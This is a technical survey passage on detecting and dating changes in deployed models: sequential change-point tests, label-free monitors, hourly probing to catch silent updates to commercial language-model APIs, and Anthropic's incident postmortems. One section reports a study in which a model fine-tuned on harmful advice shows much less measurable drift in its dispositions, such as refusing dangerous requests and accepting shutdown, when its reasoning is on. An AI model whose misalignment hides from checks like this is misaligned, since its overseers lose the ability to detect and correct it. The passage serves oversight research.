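Prinster and colleagues compared their method with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas on harmful concept shifts in three datasets, using 200 runs for each. The table below shows the average detection delay, measured in cases. In the middle columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. In the last two, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 20,000 cases.

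| Dataset | WATCH, 1% limit | Risk monitor, 1% limit | WATCH, run-length limit | Risk monitor, run-length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast as the risk monitor under the strict limit on false alarms, but the difference almost disappears on two of the three datasets under the run-length limit. Relaxing the limit lets WATCH raise an alarm 14 to 34 cases sooner, and the risk monitor more than 400 cases sooner. The looser guarantee alone probably doesn't explain so large an improvement in the risk monitor. Its run-length version is a changepoint procedure, which considers later starting points as well as the day of deployment and so avoids much of the dilution. The computation this version needs grows with the square of the record's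 length, while WATCH's grows in proportion to the length.

In early versions of the WATCH paper, the theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee wrongly stated that weighted p-values are independent of one another under any correctly specified shift. A counterexample with three observations shows that they need not be. The authors found the mistake while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Ordinary covariate shift meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid.

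Like the risk monitor, WATCH outputs an alarm but no onset. The inputs-only martingale passes its level some time after the users change, so the crossing time does not date the change. An analyst can estimate the onset from the stored path of the capital by taking the case after its lowest point. This resembles using the last reset in CUSUM, but with bets in place of likelihoods. A confidence set built from the ranks would also give a range of dates, if the cases before the onset are exchangeable.

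### A few labels and many guesses

Both methods need labels, which are often scarce. Zhang and colleagues supplement them with another model's predictions. Suppose a language model acting as judge marks 12 per cent of 1,500 unlabelled answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 18 errors, while the judge finds 11 in the same 100. The judge's estimate for those answers is 7 percentage points too low, so the corrected error rate for the 1,500 is 12 + 7, or 19 per cent.

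This estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, because the labelled cases measure the judge's bias. A good judge makes the estimate less variable, which tightens the lower bound on the running risk and makes the alarm sound earlier. The method can also rely less on the judge by multiplying its contribution by a factor, η, set according to how well the judge's verdicts tracked the true ones over the last 60 steps.

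Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. On the question-answering task, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. On images that gradually became noisier, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at step 760 instead of 800. Better judges helped more. With adaptive η, replacing a three-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4.1 moved the average alarm on the question-answering task from step 509 to step 450. By default, these tests allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, so an operator who wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer.

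The savings are modest, given that each step uses 15 extra cases. The guesses reduce the noise in the running risk, but they don't remove the healthy cases from the average. The output is again only an alarm. To date the onset, the operator could apply the same correction to short stretches of the record and look for the point where the error rate rises, but with one label per step the correction would be noisy.

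### Monitoring without any labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies models that keep adjusting their weights after deployment to the unlabelled inputs they receive, for instance to make their predictions more confident. Like the soil model, such a model can compensate for a change. In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, adaptation delayed the point at which the running risk passed the limit, so the harm began later than the change in the images.

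A monitor without labels can use the model's own uncertainty instead. Suppose a model is unsure about 30 per cent of recent cases, and that on labelled data from when it worked well, it was unsure but right on 8 per cent. The difference, 22 per cent, is a lower bound on the current error rate, provided that the share of cases on which the model is unsure but right has risen by no more than the current share on which it is sure but wrong. New users whose cases make the model unsure but not wrong could break this assumption and cause a false alarm, and nobody can check the assumption without labels.

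The method coped well with the datasets they tried, using 1,000 labelled cases for calibration and a tolerance of 5 percentage points:

- On unaltered photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the monitor raised no alarm.
- On photographs with heavy noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method.
- On satellite images from successive years, the risk rose but stayed within the tolerance, and there was no alarm.
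- On school portraits from successive years, the risk passed the limit and the monitor detected it.

The heavy noise was there from the first step, so the average contained no earlier good results to offset it. The delay would be longer for a model that had worked well for months.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a failure of the model itself. An adapting model with too high a learning rate collapsed and assigned every image to the same class, although the images were only slightly noisy. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though a collapsed model's uncertainty may be meaningless. But the alarm did not identify the cause, and the test used a tolerance of 20 points to ignore harm from the noise. For some methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal, so the team replaced it with the distance from each input to the nearest class. They acknowledge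 that delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement instead. Their method, D3M, gives the last layer of the network a probability distribution and draws many alternative sets of predictions from it. For each batch of inputs, it finds the set that disagrees most often with the network's usual answers. The operator first does this for many healthy batches to build a reference distribution much like the hydrologists'. D3M then flags a new batch if its greatest disagreement is above the 90th percentile of the reference. The idea is that inputs on which the model is likely to fail leave more room for disagreement than inputs that are merely new.

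The table gives the share of harmful batches that D3M detected, by batch size.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs, newly collected | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart-disease results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, even at 50 cases. Detectron, a rival method, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment. On the hospital records, D3M rarely raised alarms about the harmless shift over time and detected the harmful shift in age.

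D3M tests a whole batch at a time, so at best it can narrow an onset down to one batch. If it detects 74 per cent of harmful batches, it will miss the first batch made up entirely of changed cases about one time in four. About one healthy batch in ten also fails the test, so over 20 healthy batches the chance of at least one false alarm is 88 per cent, if the batches are independent. The first failed batch is therefore a poor estimate of the onset, and an operator should instead look for the point after which failures become common.

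### Batch size in two common tools

Almansour and Tonguz measured how window length affects detection with Alibi Detect and NannyML, two open-source tools that compare recent inputs with a reference set. They ran the tools on each classifier's internal representation of the aerial photographs and divided the shifted images into separate windows of 16, 32 and 64. In general, the tools detected the shift in a larger share of the longer windows. One of Alibi Detect's tests, Cramér–von Mises, did consistently well even with 16 images, while NannyML's Hellinger distance detected the shift in few of the short windows and improved with longer ones. Results for the same test also varied between classifiers and between sets of images, so no window length was best in every case.

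Longer windows take longer to fill. The reported timings exclude this delay because it depends on how fast images arrive. A drone that takes one photograph a second fills a window of 16 in 16 seconds and one of 64 in just over a minute. Besides the share of shifted windows detected, an operator needs to know the share of unshifted windows flagged by mistake, since a test that flagged every window would detect 100 per cent of the shifted ones.

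Every shifted window in this comparison contained only new images, but in use the onset will usually fall inside a window. If 48 of the 64 images in that window are old, the test may well miss the change there and flag the next window, so the operator should search both. The search dates a change in the images. Accuracy fell with that change by about 14 points for one classifier and 7 for another, but neither tool would show these losses from the inputs.

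### What late labels do to the alarm and the date

A label delay affects the alarm much more than the date. Suppose every label arrives d cases after its prediction, and the monitor needs D labelled cases from the bad period before it raises an alarm. The alarm then comes at about case

T + D + d

Delayed labels do not change the estimated onset if the analyst sorts the cases by prediction time, because the labelled cases and their order are then the same as with immediate labels.

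In the running example, CUSUM needs about 140 cases after the onset at case 1,001 to raise an alarm. Labels arrive 2,000 cases late, so the alarm comes at about case 3,141. By then the classifier has made about 2,140 decisions at the higher error rate, and about 430 of them are wrong. The analyst can still date the onset as precisely as without the delay, and so knows which decisions to review.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested a detector set to raise an alarm when precision fell by more than 5 per cent. When labels were immediate, it raised the alarm soon after the harm began. When labels were delayed, it could raise the alarm only after they arrived. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

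A monitor can estimate a model's performance before labels arrive, but the estimates can miss a sharp fall. In a 12-week example by Leest and colleagues, labels for music subscribers arrived after 37 days. Each week, the team estimated the model's performance by reproducing known data faults and changes in the subscribers on older, labelled cases. The estimates missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the team could not establish. The labels needed to detect the fall arrived in weeks 13 and 14.

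A label delay also changes which alarms count as genuine. With d at 2,000, an alarm at case 2,500 rests on labels up to case 500, so it is a false alarm even though the classifier has been misfitting since case 1,001. A confidence set's guarantee holds only for genuine alarms, so N has to be the last labelled case the monitor used (500 here), not the case arriving when the alarm sounds.

Combining a monitor of errors with a monitor of inputs requires the same care, because the input monitor has no delay. Suppose the error rate doubles at case 1,001 and an unrelated group of users arrives at case 2,500. When the error alarm sounds at case 3,141, the inputs-only martingale in WATCH may already be high, and an operator following the table of diagnoses would wrongly attribute the alarm to the new users. To avoid this, the operator should check the martingale's value at case 1,141, the last case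 whose label contributed to the alarm.

If some labels take longer to arrive than others, the estimated onset can also be wrong. Suppose customers report errors after 100 cases, but the operator accepts an answer as correct only after 500 cases without a complaint. Every labelled case between 100 and 500 cases old is then an error, so the misfit appears to have begun about 500 cases ago, whenever the operator runs the analysis. The operator can prevent this by excluding cases younger than the longest delay. The alarm comes later, but the estimated onset no longer depends on when the analysis is run.

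## Can outside users date a silent update to a language model?

A company that builds on another firm's language model usually can't see the model's weights, its release log or the instructions the provider adds to each conversation, but it can send the same prompts every hour. With the inputs fixed, any lasting change in the distribution of answers comes from the service. The cause may be the model, the software and hardware that run it, or an intermediary that passes requests along. Because the company compares new answers with old ones rather than with correct ones, it needs no labels, but the change it dates isn't necessarily a misfit.

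*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A new safety filter or a different way of routing requests counts, even if the model's weights stay the same.

The precision of the date depends on how often the user queries the model and how noisy the answers are. If a single answer reveals the change, the onset lies between the last old answer and the first new one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case, found by querying models every hour. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output when accessed through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, but not through OpenAI's own service.

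When the answers are noisy, the dating error spans a certain number of queries, so it covers more time if the user asks less often. For a shift of half a standard deviation, under the approximation used earlier, half of all estimated dates fall within 6 queries of the onset and nine in ten fall within 31. If the noise is independent from query to query, nine in ten dates are therefore within 31 hours for a user who asks hourly, a month for one who asks daily and seven months for one who asks weekly. The user may be unable to fill the gaps later, since the old version may no longer be available.

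### Two snapshots three months apart

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent.

The two versions were openly different, so there was no silent update to detect. But a user who saw the same drop under an unchanging model name would know only that something had changed at least once during those three months. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases in nineteen months under the single name deepseek-chat, or about one every two months.

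Testing more often narrows the interval in which an update could have happened, but full tests are expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a project called DailyBench ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One letter in, one token out

A language model computes a log-probability for every possible next token, and some services return the highest 5 to 20 on request. An *endpoint* is one model as served by one provider. Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter return these log-probabilities. Their method sends the letter "x", requests one output token and records the log-probabilities.

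These numbers vary a little between identical requests, because the result depends on which other requests the server processes at the same time and on which chip does the work. The method therefore compares averages. Take two sets of responses, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the average log-probability of token i in the earlier and later sets. With m tokens in all, the statistic is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₘ − bₘ|)/m

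If three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the earlier set and −0.55, −1.10 and −3.30 in the later one, S is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3, or 0.15. When a token is missing from a response, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

To judge whether S is large, the analyst pools the responses, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often S for a random split is at least as large as the observed S. This *permutation test* provides a reference distribution without a model of the noise.

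Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They made the copies by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their weights or adding noise to them, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is what guessing would give. The AUC is the probability that a comparison of the original with an altered copy scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself.

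| Method | What it asks for | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95 per cent intervals for the top two methods overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the saving is clear. The cost estimates assume one request per prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices, whereas each test in the benchmark used ten responses from each version. At that rate, which costs $0.14 a year, collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. Running a complete test every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

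The method is also more sensitive to most small changes. It reliably detected the removal of 0.1 per cent of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required the removal of about 6 per cent and model equality testing required 50 per cent. All three were poor at detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

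### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour they computed S from the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those. Applying the permutation test every hour at the 5 per cent level would have produced about 440 false alarms a year for an unchanged endpoint, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 values. The absolute threshold filters out small shifts, and the relative one avoids false alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

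Nobody knows the average run length of the twelve-standard-deviation rule. There was no record of true changes to calibrate it against, and the noise may have much heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would make the threshold less strict than it sounds.

The alarm can come up to a day after the onset. Suppose S is 2 when the earlier window holds only old responses and the later one only new responses. As new responses enter the later window, S rises steadily, passes 1.0 after 12 hours and peaks after 24. It then falls as new responses reach the earlier window. The peak comes when the boundary between the windows coincides with the onset, so the boundary's position at the peak is a better estimate of the onset than the time of the alarm. If the peak is below 1.0, the rule never flags the change.

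A user who copies the rule should calculate the running mean and standard deviation from the hours before both windows. If those statistics include every hour up to the present, the rise inflates the standard deviation. Even without noise, S would be only 10.7 standard deviations above its mean by the fourth hour of a steady rise, and fewer after that.

The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the weights. The rule flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

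No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without the true dates, nobody can measure the error in the estimated dates.

### Prompts on the border

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts whose output changes visibly after a tiny change to the model. They call these prompts *border inputs*.

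A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's choice of token is. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores that differ by g, and the temperature is τ. If no other token is in contention, the leading one appears with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ))

Now let a small update move the gap by δ. The information per query, which earlier determined how long CUSUM takes to raise an alarm, is approximately

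p(1 − p)δ²/(2τ²)

If the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4 at any temperature, so the information grows without limit as τ approaches zero. If they aren't tied, p(1 − p) shrinks so fast that the information approaches zero. The paper proves the same result for any number of tokens and calls it a phase transition.

If an update moves the logit gap between the top two tokens by 0.01 and the threshold is log 1,000, a user who starts with tied tokens needs about 550,000 queries at a temperature of 1 but only about 60 at a temperature of 0.01. The lower temperature helps little if the initial gap is 0.1. The user would still need at least 150,000 queries, because both versions give the leading token nearly every time.

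Exact ties should be rare, but computers round the scores, which makes ties more common, and small variations between requests then decide which token wins. To find border inputs, the method sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. With three tries per prompt, the method needs fewer requests on average to find each border input than with two, however rare border inputs are. A fourth try reduces that number further only if more than three-quarters of prompts are border inputs. The search succeeded on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints.

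The user then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs, and later three new answers for each. The test statistic is the *total variation distance* between the old and new answer frequencies (half the sum of their absolute differences), averaged over the inputs. On altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that used only the text of the answers reached 0.61 at that price, and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

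In the live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. The alarm therefore comes days after the crossing, but the estimated onset is still the day of the crossing. The rule can't confirm changes close to either end of the trial. It is also less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. If a prompt had two equally common answers and now gives only one of them, its distance is only about 0.5, so the average clearly exceeds the limit only if some prompts start to produce new answers.

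Eight endpoints met the rule, and one had a published date to compare. According to its changelog, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, on 29 January 2026. Changes to a DeepSeek model at two other hosts may be related to a similar changelog entry from 23 January, but that entry describes only Together's service.

### What the tests share with a likelihood ratio

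All these tests compare the hypothesis that one distribution produced both sets of answers with the hypothesis that two did. The theory of border inputs starts from the likelihood ratio itself. If token j appears Nⱼ times among the new answers, and its probability is pⱼ under the old model and qⱼ under the new one, then

log likelihood ratio = N₁ log(q₁/p₁) + N₂ log(q₂/p₂) + …

When the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong", this is the sum that CUSUM accumulates for the running classifier.

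An outside user can calculate the evidence for a collapse without knowing the new probabilities if the prompt had an even two-way tie. The old model gives three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, while a model that has collapsed onto any one token always does. Three identical answers are therefore four times as probable after a collapse, and if this happens on all five prompts, the Bayes factor is 4⁵, or 1,024. A single round of 15 requests can thus pass the threshold of 1,000, in which case the precision of the date depends on the interval between rounds.

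A simpler test in the paper flags a change whenever an old answer is missing or a new one appears. It is nearly optimal for two-way ties when the samples are large enough, but it would be useless with three answers from each of five prompts. Even if the model had not changed, at least one prompt would give three identical answers in 76 per cent of rounds, causing a false alarm.

Log-probability tracking is further from a likelihood ratio. If one token's log-probability had independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and its average moved by d between two windows of w responses, the generalised log-likelihood ratio would be wd²/(4σ²). With w = 24, σ = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this equals 24, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. S is not scaled by how much a token's log-probability normally varies, so it would be only 0.1 even if every token moved that far, and the live rule would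 not flag the change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead accumulate evidence over time. Their system sends 800 short requests to build a "fingerprint" of the endpoint, compares each new fingerprint with a baseline by a permutation test, and combines the p-values using the same kind of mathematics as an e-process. In trials on their own server, with hourly fingerprints, it flagged a new model, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next fingerprint, but took 18 fingerprints to flag a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It raised no false alarms.

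The system then makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline, so the date in its log for the temperature change would be about 18 hours late unless someone searched the stored fingerprints for an earlier onset. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of one model triggered an alarm, so there is no single onset that a user could date.

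### Different answers and worse answers

The hardware switch at Parasail changed the distribution of answers but didn't necessarily make them worse. Chauvin and colleagues also flagged a change at the provider Chutes in which the spelling of tokens changed but their probabilities didn't. They attribute it to a superficial change in the *tokenizer*, the software that divides text into tokens.

In the first version of the paper comparing GPT-4 versions, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that all the numbers were prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's default guess looked like a collapse in ability.

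The reply is right that a test using only primes can't separate knowledge from habit. But it doesn't explain the later figures of 84 and 51 per cent, which come from questions about both primes and composites. If one version always answered "prime" and the other always answered "composite", their accuracies on the same numbers would add up to 100 per cent. These add up to 135, so at least one version was doing better than a constant guess. Even so, a model may score lower on one set of prompts because it responds to them differently, without having lost an ability. GPT-4 also got better at multi-step knowledge questions, and GPT-3.5 got better at the primes.

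A user who wants to know whether a model became worse has to measure something that can be scored as better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this for *disposition*, meaning a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model turns down resources and powers that its task doesn't require. Another language model classifies the answers.

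Kaplan begins with a *null test*, in which the same model answers every question twice. Across 40 model configurations, the difference between the two rounds averaged 0.6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in two configurations, the number expected by chance. For a model that reasoned before answering, the smallest drift detectable 80 per cent of the time with the questions about resources was about 3 points. For the same model without reasoning, and for a second model, it was 6.5 to 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions.

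Reasoning can also hide a drift. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The first model's share of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower than the copy's with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points lower with reasoning on, which is well within the noise. If an operator turned reasoning off some weeks after such an update, someone monitoring the answers would date the drift to the change of setting instead of the update.

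Kaplan induced these drifts deliberately in two small open models and did not test closed models or providers' own updates. Weekly questions would date an update only coarsely, because a user would often miss a drift of 5 points between one week and the next. Hourly log-probability tracking could supply the date, and the user could then pool all the weekly answers from before that date and compare them with those from after it. This works only if the user started asking before the update.

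The model that judges the answers can change too, especially if it is a commercial service. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways of monitoring such a judge. On streams with no drift, a rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms 75 per cent of the time on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. An e-process raised false alarms about 3 per cent of the time and still detected 83 to 100 per cent of the real drifts. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if they stay the same.

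### What providers disclose

A provider's changelog could confirm an estimated date, as Together's did. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models, using public documents and ordinary access. Eight keep a changelog, but most entries concern launches and prices. At most four of the nine document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and two flag changes that affect safety. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish which version each general name currently points to. One person did the scoring, and the co-author then checked the evidence.

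None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one described in its published safety evaluation. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, which may discourage the monitoring that would reveal a silent update. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin accepts small changes but asks providers to disclose them so that users can check their own applications.

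Replicate, one of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall also examined, comes closest to making statistical methods unnecessary. It identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, and keeps old versions available. A user who recorded the hash with every query could date a new version to the interval between two queries, then ask both versions the same questions to find out which was better. A hardware change might not alter the hash, so the user would still have to monitor the answers to detect one.

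## What happens to the date when changes overlap, arrive gradually or the data are correlated?

Outside users seldom learn when a provider changed something, but Anthropic has twice published the dates after users complained that its Claude models had got worse. In both incidents, several faults overlapped. The dating methods described so far mostly assume one abrupt change in independent data, but real records can contain several changes, gradual changes or correlated data.

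### Three changes in the spring of 2026

Anthropic traced the 2026 complaints to three changes in the software around its models. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium, and it restored the old default on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at coding. The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third affected both of those and Opus 4.7.

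Each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and at first neither staff use nor internal evaluations reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid the memory bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop. None of the changes affected the API, so an outside user sending test prompts there would not have seen the problems.

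Anthropic gives no daily failure rates, so the following rates are invented. Suppose the company checks 1,000 sessions a day and 10 per cent normally fail. The lower effort raises the failure rate to 11 per cent in the half of sessions that use the default. The memory bug raises it by 20 percentage points in the tenth of sessions that resume after a long break, and the instruction raises it by 3 points in all sessions.

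| Period | Active faults | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | none | 10% |
| 4–25 March | effort | 10.5% |
| 26 March–6 April | effort, memory bug | 12.5% |
| 7–9 April | memory bug | 12% |
| 10–15 April | none | 10% |
| 16–19 April | instruction | 13% |
| From 20 April | none | 10% |

An analyst who looks for one change in the pooled record on the evening of 9 April will almost certainly choose 26 March. The log likelihood is about 13 units higher for that date than for 4 March, because a change on 4 March would require a single new rate to fit both 22 nearly normal days and 15 bad ones. The analyst would then attribute the whole problem to the memory bug and leave three weeks of sessions out of the review. A method that dates only the latest change would give 16 April if run on the 19th, and the date of the recovery if run a week later. Overlapping faults caused similar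 trouble in the soil study, where they merged into one dip or partly cancelled.

### What slicing gains

If a fault affects a share s of the traffic, the pooled failure rate rises by only s times the rise in the affected slice. The information per case grows roughly with the square of the rise, so a pooled case provides about s² times as much information as a case from the slice. The slice contains a share s of the cases, but evidence still accumulates about 1/s times as fast there as in the pooled data.

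In the example, the memory bug alone would raise the pooled rate from 10 to 12 per cent, and CUSUM would need about 3,300 cases, or more than three days, to raise an alarm. Among resumed sessions the rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, and CUSUM needs only about 45 cases, which arrive in half a day. Detection is about seven times faster, rather than the ten times predicted by the square rule, because that rule is accurate only for small rises.

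Slicing can also hide a fault. Suppose the operator monitors high-effort and medium-effort sessions separately. On 4 March many sessions move from high to medium effort. Answers at each effort level need not get worse, so both monitors may show no change even though the average user gets poorer answers. It would be safer to slice by something the change cannot alter, such as whether the user had ever chosen an effort level. The memory bug poses a different problem, because someone would have had to think of "sessions idle for more than an hour" as a slice beforehand.

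### What slicing costs

The number of extra false alarms depends on how the slices overlap. If every case belongs to exactly one slice, there are no extra false alarms per case. While nothing has changed, a slice's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic rises by 1 on average with each of its cases, so the sum of the statistics across slices also rises by 1 per case on average, as a single pooled statistic would. A threshold of log 1,000 in every slice therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 cases overall.

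An operator who monitors the pooled traffic and also divides it by model, session type and platform has overlapping slices that count every case four times. To keep the same guarantee, the operator has to raise the threshold from log 1,000 to log 4,000, which lengthens the delay for resumed sessions from 45 cases to about 54.

Monitoring slices separately adds more delay if every slice produces a value at every step, such as an hourly test score. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews this kind of monitoring. With a hundred slices, there are a hundred chances of a false alarm each hour, so the log threshold has to rise by log 100, from 6.9 to 11.5, and the delay grows by two-thirds. Separate monitoring is still worthwhile for a fault confined to a few slices, but the pooled monitor does better for a fault that affects everything, like the short-answer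 instruction. In Halme and Koivunen's simulation with 100 streams, methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when only one changed, but they lost this advantage as more streams changed.

Naming the changed slice can take more evidence than raising a general alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a monitor with a finite average run length cannot keep the expected share of false reports below 100 per cent in the worst case. Such a monitor eventually raises an alarm even if nothing changes, and every slice it names in that case is wrong.

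They propose setting the limit per step by dividing that expected share by the expected monitoring time. An acceptable share of 10 per cent over an expected 1,000 steps gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 per step. One of their procedures also lowers the threshold for each slice when it flags several together. With 100 slices and a limit of 1 in 1,000, a lone slice needs a statistic of 100,000 to be flagged, but five slices flagged together need only 20,000 each. The slices need not be independent, so the procedure still works when they share servers.

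### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers an earlier incident in which the faults lay in the infrastructure that serves the models.

| Bug | Began | Traffic affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
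| Compiler fault in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Only the routing bug has published figures for the share of requests affected. A routine change on 29 August in how the company balanced load between servers increased that share, and the worst hour came two days later. The share of requests understates how many people were affected, because about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

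Suppose again that 10 per cent of requests normally fail, and that 30 per cent of misrouted ones do. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the pooled failure rate rises from 10 to 10.16 per cent. With 1,000 checked requests a day, the 24 days from 5 to 28 August would supply only about a third of a unit of log evidence, and an alarm needs nearly seven. At the peak, with 16 per cent misrouted, the failure rate would reach 13.2 per cent. If it stayed there for the week from 29 August, a search for one change would score 29 August about 25 units higher than 5 August.

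That date would lead engineers to the load-balancing change, which made the bug worse but did not create it. Reversing the change would have reduced the harm but left the bug in place. Complaints spiked on 29 August, and Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect them even to that change.

A log of where each request went could have dated this bug without statistics, because it would have shown when short requests began going to servers meant for long ones. The company relied on evaluations that it now calls too noisy. These evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

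Even the published dates are uncertain by about a day. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, listed two bugs on 9 September and dated one of them from 26 August to 5 September. The postmortem, published eight days later, described three bugs. It dates the compiler fault's release to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another, and puts the first rollback on 4 September. This incident therefore can't be used to test whether a dating method is accurate to the hour.

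### A gradual climb has several dates

Suppose the classifier's error rate climbs steadily from 10 to 20 per cent over 1,000 cases and then stays there. Several dates could reasonably count as the onset.

| Date | Case of the climb |
|---|---|
| First departure from 10% | 1 |
| Error rate passes a 12% tolerance | 200 |
| Abrupt-change estimate, made when the climb ends | about 300 |
| Abrupt-change estimate, made long afterwards | about 450 |

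Both abrupt-change figures assume that the analyst knows the old rate. At the end of the climb, the best single split is near case 300, where it balances the number of cases after the split against their average rise. As more cases arrive at 20 per cent, the estimated new rate approaches 20 per cent, and it fits the cases better than the old rate only once the climb passes 14.5 per cent, near case 450. The estimated date therefore moves 150 cases later even though nothing new has gone wrong. The estimate also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 190 cases in the second situation.

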